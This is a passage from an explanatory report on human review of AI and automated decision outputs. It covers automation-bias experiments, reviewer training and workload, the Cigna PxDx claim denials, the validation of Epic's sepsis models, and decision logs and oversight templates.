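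The practice did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. At the end of the session the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which trainees practised with wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received a warning, but they were no more watchful for missed alarms. Training therefore has to include each way a system can fail. Radiologists, for example, need to practise both rejecting false alerts and finding bleeds that the tool missed.

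Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students. All had learned to diagnose faults by hand, passed a test and been warned to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen it fail followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

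Almost all of that difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the final error. Among them, none of the 22 with an early failure followed the wrong advice, compared with six of the 22 without one. Among students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses, two with an early failure followed it, compared with three without one. These groups are too small to show that the protection faded, but the results also don't show that it lasts for a two-hour session, let alone for months of work with a reliable tool.

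Telling people to check more would not have prevented all the errors. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake, and four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. An organisation that judges reviewers' care by logging whether they opened the source document would have counted all five as careful.

### Trials with consultants and doctors

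Most AI courses for professionals offer explanation and advice but little practice with AI failures. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* is an unusual study because the researchers assigned training at random. They worked with Boston Consulting Group, which enrolled 758 of its consultants in 2023. About half had to find the cause of a company's problems from figures and interviews. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4, then the most capable model available, was likely to get it wrong. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts for it.

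| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

According to the firm's own account by Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, the overview also covered the technology's limitations, yet people who were warned about wrong answers still did not challenge them. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident, but add that this does not mean all training fails. Better prompts may instead have produced more persuasive wrong answers, which would fit the higher coherence scores. The harm from the overview is also uncertain. With about 120 people in each group, trained users of GPT-4 did 11 points worse than untrained users, with a 95% range from 23 points worse to about one point better, which rules out a large benefit on this task.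 The overview seems to have taught people how to use the tool but not when to doubt it, since it slightly improved quality on work that GPT-4 did well.

A model's errors can still mislead staff after a longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Physicians given error-free suggestions by a model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given suggestions with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of each group did so.

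Help during review can improve physicians' scores beyond training alone. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave wrong advice on three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't show that they became better at finding errors, since they may have just trusted the traffic light. If the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would mislead physicians too.

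Results with students are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites work co-authored by Aru in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT advice. The spacecraft experiments suggest that the most important comparison is between a lecture and practice on the tool's actual failures, but neither the consultants' experiment nor the two physician trials included it.

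### The risk of rejecting good output

Staff who practise on examples of AI failures may come to distrust a system that is usually right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Many users are already too sceptical. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI more common than over-reliance, and the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre experiment made little use of tools that would have improved their choices.

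People who resist bad AI advice can also be more likely to reject good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts did an art task with AI help. Those who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). This compares different people, so it doesn't show that training someone to resist bad advice would make them worse at using good advice. But it suggests that some people who seem good at catching errors are just harder to persuade.

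In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, through several versions of an interface. With one version, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With another, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. Participants were about equally poor at telling right advice from wrong with both versions (the sensitivity index, d′, is about 0.31 for the first and 0.38 for the second), so counting only the overrides of wrong advice would make the first version look better than it was.

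A course can also make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct outputs. Suppose this happens to the reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, and the false-alarm rate doubles to 10%. The reviewer will catch about three more errors but wrongly flag 49 more correct outputs. The course will look like a success if only its effect on the hit rate is reported.

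Distrust does less damage when it leads people to look more closely at the evidence. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, an early failure sharply reduced trust in the aid, and trust recovered slowly. The students who had seen the failure then checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and took no longer to decide.

Trainees who have just spent a morning on a system's worst mistakes may well overestimate how common those mistakes are. This is a reason to include correct outputs in every exercise and to tell trainees how often the system is right.

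### A training cycle

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) contains most elements of a continuing training programme. The EDPS wrote it so that EU institutions could assess themselves, and it is based more on judgement than on trials.

The programme starts with mandatory onboarding on what the system can do, where its limits are and how it may fail. Radiologists at Medica, for example, could learn what the audit found about their bleed detector's false alerts and missed bleeds. Staff can't work out such weaknesses from how hard a task seems to them, because the AI may do one task well and another badly even when both look equally difficult to a person. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* takes its title from this problem.

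The next step is exercises, which the EDPS recommends building from known failures. Hospitals already do something similar with human errors. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes a scheme by Taussig and colleagues in which senior residents present selected misreadings to junior ones for discussion. But discussing a known mistake gives trainees no practice at noticing it, which is the hardest part, so they should work through the original cases before anyone tells them which outputs were wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends running simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and teaching clinicians to make their own assessment before they see the AI's.

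Once staff are doing the real work, organisations can continue their training by planting errors in the AI's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends doing this regularly, provided it harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. Reviewers learn most if they are told soon afterwards whether they caught the error, as airport screeners are. They also need to be told when they have rejected correct outputs, or the feedback will only make them more suspicious.

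When the provider updates the system, the organisation has to repeat some of this work, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. Suppose a new version of the contract tool reads annexes properly but sometimes confuses which party owes what. Reviewers who trained on the old version will spend their time on the annexes and may overlook the new fault. The organisation can run the new version on its collection of past failures before staff start using it, and remove from the exercises the cases the tool now gets right. It can also test the tool on fresh contracts to look for new mistakes, which the old cases alone won't reveal.

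Training is also no substitute for a sound system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises organisations to keep it out of use until they have fixed the problem.

### How much training staff get

Few workers seem to receive this kind of training. Censuswide surveyed 2,000 British workers for O'Reilly, a company that sells training, and TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reported the results in October 2026. Only 16% had received AI training related to their role, and 35% had received no AI training or guidance. The rest presumably received more general training or guidance, which is unlikely to have covered how their particular tools fail.

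In the same survey, 24% said they verify AI answers before acting on them, and 39% said they had acted on an answer that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. O'Reilly, which recommends more training, has a commercial interest in these figures. The survey covered AI use among workers in general, so it doesn't show how well employers prepare the smaller group whose job is to review a system's output. It also can't show whether training would lead more people to verify answers, since workers whose employers train them may differ in many other ways from those whose employers don't.

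## Allocating time for review

Even a well-trained reviewer can check only so many outputs in a day. The review time an organisation needs is the number of outputs multiplied by the minutes each check takes. If its reviewers have less time than that, the organisation must leave some outputs unchecked, check faster, produce less or find more reviewers. If nobody chooses among these options, each reviewer has to work out how to handle a full queue.

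### Thirty hours to check 600 outputs

Suppose a housing office uses an AI tool to draft 600 decision letters a day, and 5% of them (30 letters) contain a serious mistake. A proper check against the applicant's file takes 6 minutes and catches 80% of mistakes. Checking every letter this way would take 60 hours, but the reviewers have only 30 hours between them. They could spend 3 minutes on every letter and catch 55% of the mistakes. Or they could check half the letters properly, choosing them either at random or with a risk score that puts 80% of the mistakes in the riskier half.

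| | Letters checked | Mistakes among them | Hit rate | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, 6 minutes each | 300 | 15 | 80% | 12 | 18 |
| All letters, 3 minutes each | 600 | 30 | 55% | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Riskier half, 6 minutes each | 300 | 24 | 80% | 19.2 | 10.8 |

The ranking depends mainly on the share of mistakes the quick check catches and the quality of the risk score. The 3-minute check would be the worst option if it caught less than 40% of mistakes and the best if it caught more than 64%. Reviewing the riskier half beats the quick check only if that half contains at least 69% of the mistakes. If the risk score were no better than chance, that half would contain 50%.

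How many more errors a reviewer misses by hurrying depends on the work. Three minutes may be enough to notice a missing signature. But if finding the right document in the file takes four minutes, a three-minute check will catch almost none of the errors that only that document reveals. An office can measure the difference by planting errors and testing its reviewers at both a hurried and a normal pace.

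The table also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. An office that worries most about wrongly refusing people a home might check every refusal and few approvals, even if approvals contain just as many mistakes.

### Experiments on time pressure

Few experiments measure how reviewers' reliance on AI changes when they have less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate displayed. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

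| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = fully adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements replaced by the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Rushed experts with AI did better on average than unrushed experts without it. But the rushed experts relied more on the AI, and when it led them to abandon a correct judgement, they ended up further from the truth. With only 19 such cases in each column, the difference in the last row could be due to chance. A manager who looked only at average accuracy might miss these problems and conclude that it was safe to cut review time.

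For the fourth row, Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and making one in 38. Some of the 38 may have had little to do with the AI, since people seldom give the same estimate twice and the experiment had no second round without AI for comparison.

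Rosbach and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier research. In one study, time pressure made people depend more on automation, and in another it made them depend less. They also point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, which a countdown doesn't reproduce. A pathologist with a long queue can spend an extra minute on a hard case and make it up on easy ones, but the countdown prevented this. On the other hand, the experiment was too short to show what happens after six hours of rushing.

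### When errors are rare

As in airport baggage screening, radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12%.

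The problem grows as an AI tool improves. If the share of wrong letters at the housing office falls from 5% to 1%, fewer mistakes will reach applicants, but reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain. Sorting by risk partly counteracts this. When 5% of all letters are wrong, 8% of those in the riskier half are wrong. Only 2% are wrong in the other half, so reviewers who glance through those letters will have even less reason to expect a mistake.

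### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna gave its reviewers far less than three minutes. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks it for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

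Internal documents showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes per claim, the work would have taken 30,000 hours, or roughly 90 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

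According to former executives, an ordinary review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. PxDx avoided that cost by refusing claims instead, which left patients to pay for any mistakes. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It went ahead after estimating that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

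Cigna would have learned of few of the mistakes, since one of its documents estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna called his vitamin D test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, since the review happens after treatment, nobody is denied care. It also denied that doctors reject claims without examining them. The company later added that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025), its formal answer to a lawsuit, repeats that PxDx isn't an algorithm. The news organisations describe it as a simple matching rule, which is very different from a language model. But a doctor who signs refusals without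 reading them is no more likely to catch a matching rule's mistakes than a language model's.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and it dismissed part of the case. It let other plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna had broken its duty to the members of its health plans. The plans stated that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they controlled PxDx. The judge disagreed that the plans' wording allows an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as quoted in Hilton (2025), *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

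At that stage a court generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked to bring the case on behalf of 3 million members. The trial is due to start on 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a scheduling document from both sides.

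### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms were worth a second radiologist's time. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's scans without AI. In the other, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

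| | Two readers, no AI | AI decides one or two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had not found. This was needed because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer were missed. The rate of these later cancers was lower with AI, but the difference was small enough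 to be due to chance. The result met the trial's aim of showing that the rate was not meaningfully worse with AI.

Besides allocating readers, the AI marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or above, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the scans and how much from the marks. The radiologists turned the marks on only after reading each scan, which gave them a chance to form their own view first.

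The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, however. Hernström and colleagues wanted them to know when cancer was likely, so that they would miss fewer cancers among high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms among low-risk ones. The trial was designed to take advantage of how people respond to rare targets. But a radiologist may be less likely to spot a cancer in a scan that the AI has wrongly scored as low-risk. The overall results suggest that this risk did not outweigh the benefits.

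The radiologists also did not simply agree with the AI. The researchers told them to call women back for further tests if the AI placed them in about the highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists called back only 39% of these women. Most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, so they had far more practice than many people who review AI outputs.

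MASAI supports spending review time where the risk is greatest, but it doesn't show that organisations can leave low-risk outputs unchecked, because a radiologist read every scan. Its score also estimated the risk of cancer, whereas the housing office needs a score that estimates the risk that the AI's letter is wrong. That risk is harder to estimate if the AI makes its worst mistakes confidently. The 44% saving is in the number of readings, so the saving in hours was smaller if each reading took longer with AI.

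### From writing to checking

Generative AI can create a shortage of reviewers. Suppose a consultant takes two hours to write a report and a colleague takes 20 minutes to check it. One checker can keep up with six writers. If AI cuts the writing time to 20 minutes, each writer produces enough to occupy a checker full time. Checking may also become harder, because people notice some of a report's problems when they write it themselves and may miss them when AI writes it. An AI agent that keeps asking for approval can also fill a checker's day.

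The University of Hong Kong's *The Verification Shift* (2026) argues that firms must now move their skilled staff from writing, analysis and coding to checking assumptions and tracing evidence. Good measurements of this shift are scarce. *The Work You Can Stand Behind*, a newsletter essay, cites a survey in which workers said that AI saved them 11 hours a week but that they spent 6.4 of those hours supervising and repairing its output. If that is right, the real saving is 4.6 hours, and a manager who plans around the full 11 will overestimate it by more than a factor of two. The figures are workers' own estimates, though, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

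In a small exercise described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline marks or on mistakes they had learned to expect from the AI. Some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a poor way to find errors and a reason for the organisation to choose which answers they check.

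### Limits on workload and slower deployment

An organisation can calculate a daily limit from its own figures. At 6 minutes per check, the housing office's 30 hours cover 300 letters. But reviewers also need time to correct what they find. If they flag 5% of correct letters by mistake and spend 10 minutes on each flagged letter, the limit falls to about 260. It should be lower if they need breaks or if some cases are unusually complicated.

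A daily limit of 260 letters only helps if the organisation also decides what happens to the rest. If the software sends them automatically, the limit protects the reviewer but leaves those applicants exposed to mistakes. Holding the letters for review the next day reduces that risk, but the delay can also harm applicants. If the queue grows every day, the office needs more reviewers or fewer letters.

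Protected review time means hours on the rota when reviewers do nothing else, so that other tasks don't distract them. These hours can come from the time AI saves, if the organisation doesn't immediately assign that time to other work. AJMC, a healthcare journal, reported that Gommers suggested using radiologists' saved time for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. A hospital that does this still has to leave radiologists enough time for the readings that remain.

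Managers can check whether reviewers use the time set aside for review by recording how long they spend on each output. An average of 1.2 seconds shows that reviewers are not reading the outputs. An average of six minutes is much weaker evidence that they are, because an output can be open on the screen while the reviewer does something else. For the same reason, software that blocks the approve button for a minimum time may only make reviewers wait.

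If the office sorts letters by risk, it should still check some of the low-risk ones at random, or it won't find out if the score stops working. Suppose it moves 30 of its 300 daily checks to the low-risk half. It will catch about 1.4 fewer mistakes a day, though the loss will be smaller if it gives up the checks on the least risky letters it was reviewing. Over 20 working days, reviewers will check 600 low-risk letters and should find about 10 mistakes. Finding 25 would be a clear warning that the riskier half no longer contains most of the mistakes.

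The office could also introduce the tool more slowly. If it used AI for only 300 letters a day, reviewers could check them all properly and about three mistakes would get through, compared with 10.8 under the best option in the table. Staff would have to write the other 300 letters themselves, which takes time, and they would make some mistakes too. A slow start is therefore most attractive while the office still has its old process and experienced staff to carry it out. The office could then use AI for more letters as it hires reviewers, or as tests with planted errors show that reviewers can check faster without missing more.

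## Documentation and access to evidence

A reviewer can check a housing letter in six minutes only if the applicant's file is at hand. Knowing which mistakes the AI tool tends to make also helps. Staff who evaluate the whole system need other information, such as test results and a record of reviewers' corrections.

| Document | Who supplies it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and test results | Provider | What is the system for, where does it fail, and how did it do in the provider's tests? |
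| Local test | Deployer | How well does it do on our own cases? |
| Notice of a version change | Provider | Is this still the system we tested? |
| Evidence behind an output | The system and the case file | Is this output right? |
| Decision log | Reviewers | What do our staff keep correcting, and why? |

A provider's published results may not be enough to replace a local test, as the Epic Sepsis Model shows. But because those results already exist, the local test is the step organisations are most tempted to skip.

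### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

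*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the independent check mentioned earlier. It used records from the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, which limits how much the alerts could have added to ordinary care. The alert threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

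Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why Epic's accuracy figure was higher than his team's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its figure therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients. Anyone reading a provider's test results should therefore find out what counted as a correct prediction.

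A single national figure would also have hidden differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions. A hospital's own test of the model can also go out of date, even if the software doesn't change. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a surge in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began.

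### Epic's new model

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. Epic adopted the current international definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use.

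Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new model at four health systems that had done this:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

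The new model outperformed the old one everywhere, and its AUCs were close to or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But most alerts were still false, and the right threshold varied widely between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. The AUC also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, when the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

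*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two very different results for the same patients at three Boston-area hospitals. The researchers first used one score per stay, either the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then checked the scores hour by hour, as staff would encounter them, to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. These hospitals used a version of the model without local training, which may have done worse than a tuned one.

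The two studies also differ on muting repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend it to reduce the burden on staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that mattered. A hospital therefore needs to test the model with the muting rule it plans to use.

More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, three years after the new one came out, so telling customers about a better version does not ensure that they install it.

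### Explanations and sources

Reviewers who check one output at a time need evidence about that case more than they need an AUC. Many tools offer an explanation, such as a heat map on a scan or a paragraph of reasons. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations improved overall results because most of the advice was right, but there was no sign that they helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

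*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Source citations reduced reliance on incorrect answers, as did visible inconsistencies in the explanations. The review distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from those that only make it look more authoritative. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they don't help people verify the answer.

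But in the experiment with 46 physicians described earlier, wrong advice was far more persuasive when it came with a citation. A likely reason the results differ is that some people check the source, which helps them, while others are reassured just by seeing it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that both explanations and sources can make users less willing to ask follow-up questions, and that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile.

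Suppose the housing tool refuses an applicant because their income is too high. A paragraph explaining the income limit will read just as well if the tool has misread the income. A link to the right line of the payslip lets the reviewer check the figure in seconds. But the link won't reveal a document that the tool overlooked, so reviewers still need the whole file. An AI agent's account of its own work can have similar gaps.

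### Decision logs

When reviewers correct an AI system's outputs without recording why, each correction helps one applicant or patient, but the organisation learns nothing about the system. A decision log collects these corrections, and each entry needs to include the case, the system's version, its output, the final decision and the reason for any change.

Suppose eight reviewers at the housing office check 300 letters a day, and the provider installs a new version after ten working days. Over the next ten days, each reviewer corrects about 25 letters. In three or four of these, the tool has counted the income of someone who no longer lives with the applicant. That is too few for any one reviewer to suspect a pattern. But an analyst who reads the log sees the same reason 28 times and looks up every checked letter in which someone had left the household:

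| | Letters checked | Letters corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, someone has left | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Old version, all other letters | 2,900 | 174 | 6% |
| New version, someone has left | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| New version, all other letters | 2,900 | 174 | 6% |

The overall share of corrected letters rose only from 5.9% to 6.7%, which a manager could easily ignore. The log points to a specific fault that the update probably introduced. The office can warn its reviewers, check all such letters and send the provider 28 examples. The analyst also needed the approved letters to calculate the percentages, so a log of overrides alone would not have been enough.

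A log records only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so if every reviewer overlooks the same fault, the log will show a series of approvals. The EDPS therefore recommends auditing a sample of logged decisions, for example 10%, that includes different kinds of outcome. At the housing office, that would mean rechecking 30 letters a day, which would take three hours at six minutes each.

Staff may also fill in the log without giving useful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. They typed their own reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

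More specific choices can produce better evidence. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analysed an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again. This suggests that many alerts appeared before the doctor had a reading they trusted. Some of the 98 written comments said that another doctor was responsible or that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. Each problem calls for a different change to the alert.

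Some faults come from how several people's work fits together. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that appears if a doctor starts checking a new patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished. The doctor sees only a nuisance, but someone who compares many cases can see that the order of work causes the alert.

Reviewers should record their reasons when they make each decision. If they wait until the end of a shift, they may have forgotten the reason and give whichever one sounds most acceptable. Records that staff write later for another purpose carry a similar risk, as Epic found with billing codes.

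### A template for human oversight

Someone also has to read these documents and act on them. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who does this. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, its users and their organisational setting. It then sets out who oversees individual outputs, who looks for problems across many cases, and who enforces rules and contracts. For each group, it records what they monitor, how they assess risk, how they decide and how they intervene.

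One of their worked examples covers an AI tool that helps radiologists read head scans, much like Medica's. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| | Individual scans | Many scans over time | Rules and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Reporting radiologists | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators |
| What they monitor | The AI's flags and marks, the scan, the patient's history | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Audit findings, reports of harm |
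| When | During every reading | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Override the AI, get a second opinion | Restrict or suspend the tool, change training | Require retraining, withdraw approval |
| What may fail | Misleading heat maps, unreliable confidence scores | Incomplete logs, averages that hide serious errors | Late or incomplete reports |

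Gaube and colleagues also completed the template for hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring example, they noticed that two people shared the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other. Filling in a template can reveal problems like this, but Gaube and colleagues have not tested whether organisations that use their template catch more errors.

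The head-scan example lists changes in alert rates as a warning sign but doesn't specify how large a change should trigger an investigation or how quickly someone must respond. A hospital would need to add those figures and the names of the people responsible. Otherwise it could complete the template and still take months to react to a faulty update.

### Supplier secrecy and contract terms

Outsiders learned about Epic's new model piecemeal. STAT obtained company documents about the changes, and Wong and colleagues cite a video call with Epic staff for the company's own test results. Hospitals that bought the model may have known more, but a deployer should not have to rely on informal conversations to find out how a provider tested its product.

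For a short time, American rules required more disclosure. A rule from late 2023 made developers of certified health software disclose 31 kinds of information about how they built, tested and maintained each predictive tool (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. In October 2026 the federal health technology office, ONC, published a rule that ends the requirement on 28 December.

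According to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC reasoned that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. That is a problem, because a doctor with a full ward won't read 31 entries about every tool. But the staff who choose and test a hospital's software have more reason to read them, and TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Reviewers may need only a one-page list of the tool's known faults and what to check for each.

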